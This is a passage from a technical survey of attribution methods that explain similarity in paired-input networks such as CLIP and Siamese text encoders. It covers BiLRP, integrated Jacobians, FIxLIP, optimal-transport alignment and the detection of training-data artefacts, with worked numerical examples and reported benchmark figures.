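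Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found similar problems in networks that learn representations without class labels. They built a classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical image network, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. However, the scans came from two sources, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19 from one of them. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP had matched scans of COVID-19 patients by the text annotations on the images. This finding did not require knowing where each scan came from.

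CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions, matched two images of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. All three matched photos of fish by the people in them. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured the accuracy of classifiers built on these networks when the misleading cue no longer helped identify the class.

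| Network | Change to the test | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo added to every truck image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Only fish images with people, classes rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | Only fish images with people, classes rebalanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |

These drops support the explanations, but they are modest, so most correct classifications probably did not depend on the cue. The truck result is clearer evidence because it compares the same images before and after one alteration. The fish images with people may be harder to classify for other reasons, although a network trained with class labels was generally more stable across such changes.

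### Integrated gradients for two inputs

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to networks that encode two texts separately and then compare them. With *a* and *b* as the texts and *r* and *r′* as their baselines, they start from

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r′) + f(r, r′)

This is the joint effect of replacing both baselines with the real texts. When the similarity *f* is an inner product of representations *e*, the expression equals

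[e(a) − e(r)] · [e(b) − e(r′)]

Integrated gradients can split every number in each bracket over the parts of one text. Multiplying the two splits gives the attribution of a pair:

Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · [Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ] · (bⱼ − r′ⱼ)

Here Jᵃₖᵢ is the average slope of the representation's *k*-th number with respect to part *i*, along the straight line from the baseline to the text. Möller and colleagues call the table of these slopes an integrated Jacobian. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP also takes a product of two such tables, but computes their entries with propagation rules.

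The pairs sum to the similarity only if the three terms with a baseline are zero. Möller and colleagues ensure this by shifting all representations so that a text of padding tokens (blank filler) becomes the zero vector. They also replace cosine similarity with the inner product and fine-tune the network, so the method explains a modified network. The best modified network's cosine similarities had a correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings (where 100 is perfect), compared with 87.6 for its standard version. But the pairs add up to the inner product, which had a correlation of only 82.6.

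In one example, the method matched "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. The table depends on the layer used, even though each version sums to the same score. In another example, the word "poorly" had negative pairs in two intermediate layers but not in the output representation, where about 95% of all pairs were positive. Later layers can be more practical because they need fewer steps. In one network, 50 steps along the line were enough for the ninth layer, while the estimates for early layers had not converged after 2,500. However, each word's vector in the later layers also contains information from neighbouring words.

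Showing only the strongest matches can be misleading. The top 5% of pairs summed to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. At least 78% of the pairs were needed to bring that deviation below 5 points.

### Matching captions with images

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) generalised the formula to two different encoders and applied it to unmodified CLIP networks. They use a black image and a caption of padding tokens as baselines, and assume that the three baseline terms are close to zero. If an image and caption have a similarity of 0.30 and these terms are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the pairs sum to 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17 instead of 0.30.

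One test measured how often the image patch with the highest attribution for a word lay inside a box annotators had drawn around the object. The figures are for OpenAI's CLIP on two sets of captioned photographs.

| Method | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Products of word and patch vectors | 38.1% | 37.4% |
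| InteractionLIME, a fitted approximation | 34.9% | 33.1% |

Integrated Jacobians also selected the patches whose removal lowered the similarity fastest. For removing words, InteractionLIME did about as well.

When an image and its caption both contained two objects, the attribution between an object's name and its own region was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between a name and the other object's region was negative in 65.6%, which suggests that mismatches often lower CLIP's similarity score. About half of the worst failures came from scenes where objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball courts.

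The boxes mark where an object is, not what CLIP used, so a miss could come from either the method or the network. But fine-tuning another version of CLIP on similar photographs raised the hit rate on COCO from 63.3% to 83.2% with the same method, so the network probably caused many of the earlier misses.

In a better test, Moeller and colleagues kept the inputs natural by replacing an object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In a hand-checked sample of 100 pairs, both the similarity and the attribution to the original object's region fell in 95.2% of cases. On automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%.

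Pairs across the two inputs leave out interactions within each input. Whether a patch matches "wheel", for instance, may depend on the patches around it. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, include both kinds in a method called FIxLIP. They mask different parts of the image and caption, then fit the formula

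similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where the sums run over the visible parts and all pairs of visible parts. Each part stays visible with probability *p*, and a high *p* avoids images with so much missing that they are unrecognisable. Because CLIP encodes images and captions separately, 100 masked images and 100 masked captions give 10,000 similarity scores from only 200 encodings.

An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens together have 25,425 pairs of parts, so Baniecki and colleagues sometimes limit the fit to the most important parts or to pairs of one patch and one token. They report that FIxLIP outperforms methods that score only single parts.

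*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical image-text network. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians to predict which parts of a scene people look at as they process language. Predicting gaze successfully is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the network.

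### Networks with built-in matching

Some networks directly compare the parts of two inputs when making a prediction. In natural language inference, a network decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Many strong networks for this task used attention to align the two sentences, much as translation networks do.

Tay, Luu and Hui (2018), in *Compare, Compress and Propagate*, take each word of one sentence and compute a weighted average of the words aligned with it in the other. They compare the word with this average in three ways, by joining the two vectors, subtracting them, and multiplying them entry by entry. They then compress each result *x* into one number:

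Z(x) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

The last sum accounts for interactions between entries of *x*. The network appends the three numbers to the word's vector, and an LSTM processes the result. On SNLI, a standard dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, the network was 88.5% accurate, compared with 85.9% for a version without attention between the sentences.

The three numbers are easy to display, and the one from subtraction is meant to detect contradictions. But they pass through the LSTM and several more layers before they affect the logits, so they are not shares of the prediction.

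Attention also gives every pair some weight, which makes the alignment harder to read. Optimal transport is another way to align two texts. It treats each text as weight spread over its words, and finds the plan that moves the weight from one text to the other over the smallest total distance. Suppose each text has two words with weight 0.5 each, and the distance is 0 between matching words and 1 otherwise. The best plan moves 0.5 between each matching pair and nothing between the other pairs.

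The Sinkhorn algorithm makes this search suitable for training a network. In its basic form, it raises *e* to the power of minus each cost, then rescales the rows and columns until they have the right totals. In the example, each match gets 0.37 and each mismatch still gets 0.13.

In *Rationalizing Text Matching*, Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020) added constraints that make the alignments sparse and let developers control how sparse they are. Their networks learned without annotated alignments. On four datasets, they report very sparse selections with about the same accuracy as strong attention networks. A sparse alignment is easier to inspect, but a selected word's vector can still contain evidence from words that were left out.

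A network can also match whole passages. In *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, Schmaltz and Beam (2020) used a single BERT network with added memory layers on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The network first encodes claims and passages separately, which makes a broad search fast, then processes the best candidates together with the claim to compare them more closely. It was significantly more accurate than networks that relied only on knowledge stored in their parameters, and it approached the accuracy of some systems that used several networks.

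Users can change this network's output by editing the text it retrieves. They can also change it through the exemplar database, because Schmaltz and Beam extended exemplar auditing to matched claims and evidence. The retrieved text is part of the computation, as in kNN-LM, but finding which words link that text to the claim would still require a pairwise method.

### One sum over examples and their parts

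The three kinds of decomposition can be combined for a last-layer logit. A representer sum gives the logit as Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f), and each inner product splits over pairs of parts. Substituting one into the other gives

logit = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ αᵢ Aᵢⱼₖ

where Aᵢⱼₖ is the contribution to the inner product from part *j* of training example *i* and part *k* of the new input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* works out part of this sum for a linear model, without splitting it over the features of the test input. The full formula is just algebra, so it guarantees the total but not that the terms are useful.

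For example, let the new input be the text with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3). The first training text has (2, 0) and (0, 1) and a weight α of 0.8. The second has (0, 2) and (2, 2) and a weight of −0.2. The logit then has eight terms:

| Training word | Input word (1, 0) | Input word (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First text, (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| First text, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second text, (0, 2) | 0 | −0.3 |
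| Second text, (2, 2) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0 |

The first training text contributes 1.0 and the second −0.7, so the logit is 0.3. The largest single term belongs to the input word (0, 3), but that word's terms cancel because the last layer's weights are 0.8 × (1, 0.5) − 0.2 × (1, 2) = (0.6, 0). The second weight is zero, so the word has no effect on this logit through the vector it adds. A user who saw only the strongest match would wrongly conclude that it does.

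The number of terms also grows quickly. With 10,000 training texts of 100 words each and an input of the same length, the sum has 100 million terms. In a deep network, the sum is exact only if the conditions of both methods hold, and it has the limits of both methods.

### Finding artefacts in training data

Other methods combine feature and example attribution without requiring the terms to add up to the logit. They aim to find dataset artefacts, which are accidental patterns that predict a label, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in one class. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that highlights the features of influential training texts that mattered most for a given prediction. The method recovered previously reported artefacts and found some that were apparently new. In a small user study,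 it was the most helpful method for finding a planted artefact. Its biggest weakness is that it requires a good validation set, since it may miss an artefact if the predictions a user chooses to explain do not expose it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, by Bacha and George, does the same for images. They compare the gradients of the loss on a training image and a test image, then measure how sensitive the similarity of these gradients is to each pixel of the training image. To test the method, they trained a network for one more step on a partly masked image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the 20% of pixels with the highest scores, and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. This test measures an actual effect on the network, but only the effect of a single extra step.

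They also planted an artefact by adding a red square to training photos of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. On one such test image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, because its map could not show a square that was missing from the image. The combined method highlighted the square in the most influential training photo. A sum over matched pairs might also miss the square, which has no counterpart in the test image and so would add little to any product.

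*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) links training examples to features inside a language model rather than to parts of the input. It estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples changed the association between a feature and the model's refusals. One feature responded to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Fine-tuning strengthened its association with refusal, and examples of refusing harmful requests had a larger effect than examples of answering harmless ones. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activity by about the same amount, so the difference came mainly from how much they changed the probability of refusing. The paper suggests that a larger or more targeted set of examples could correct the feature's association with refusal, which further fine-tuning could test.
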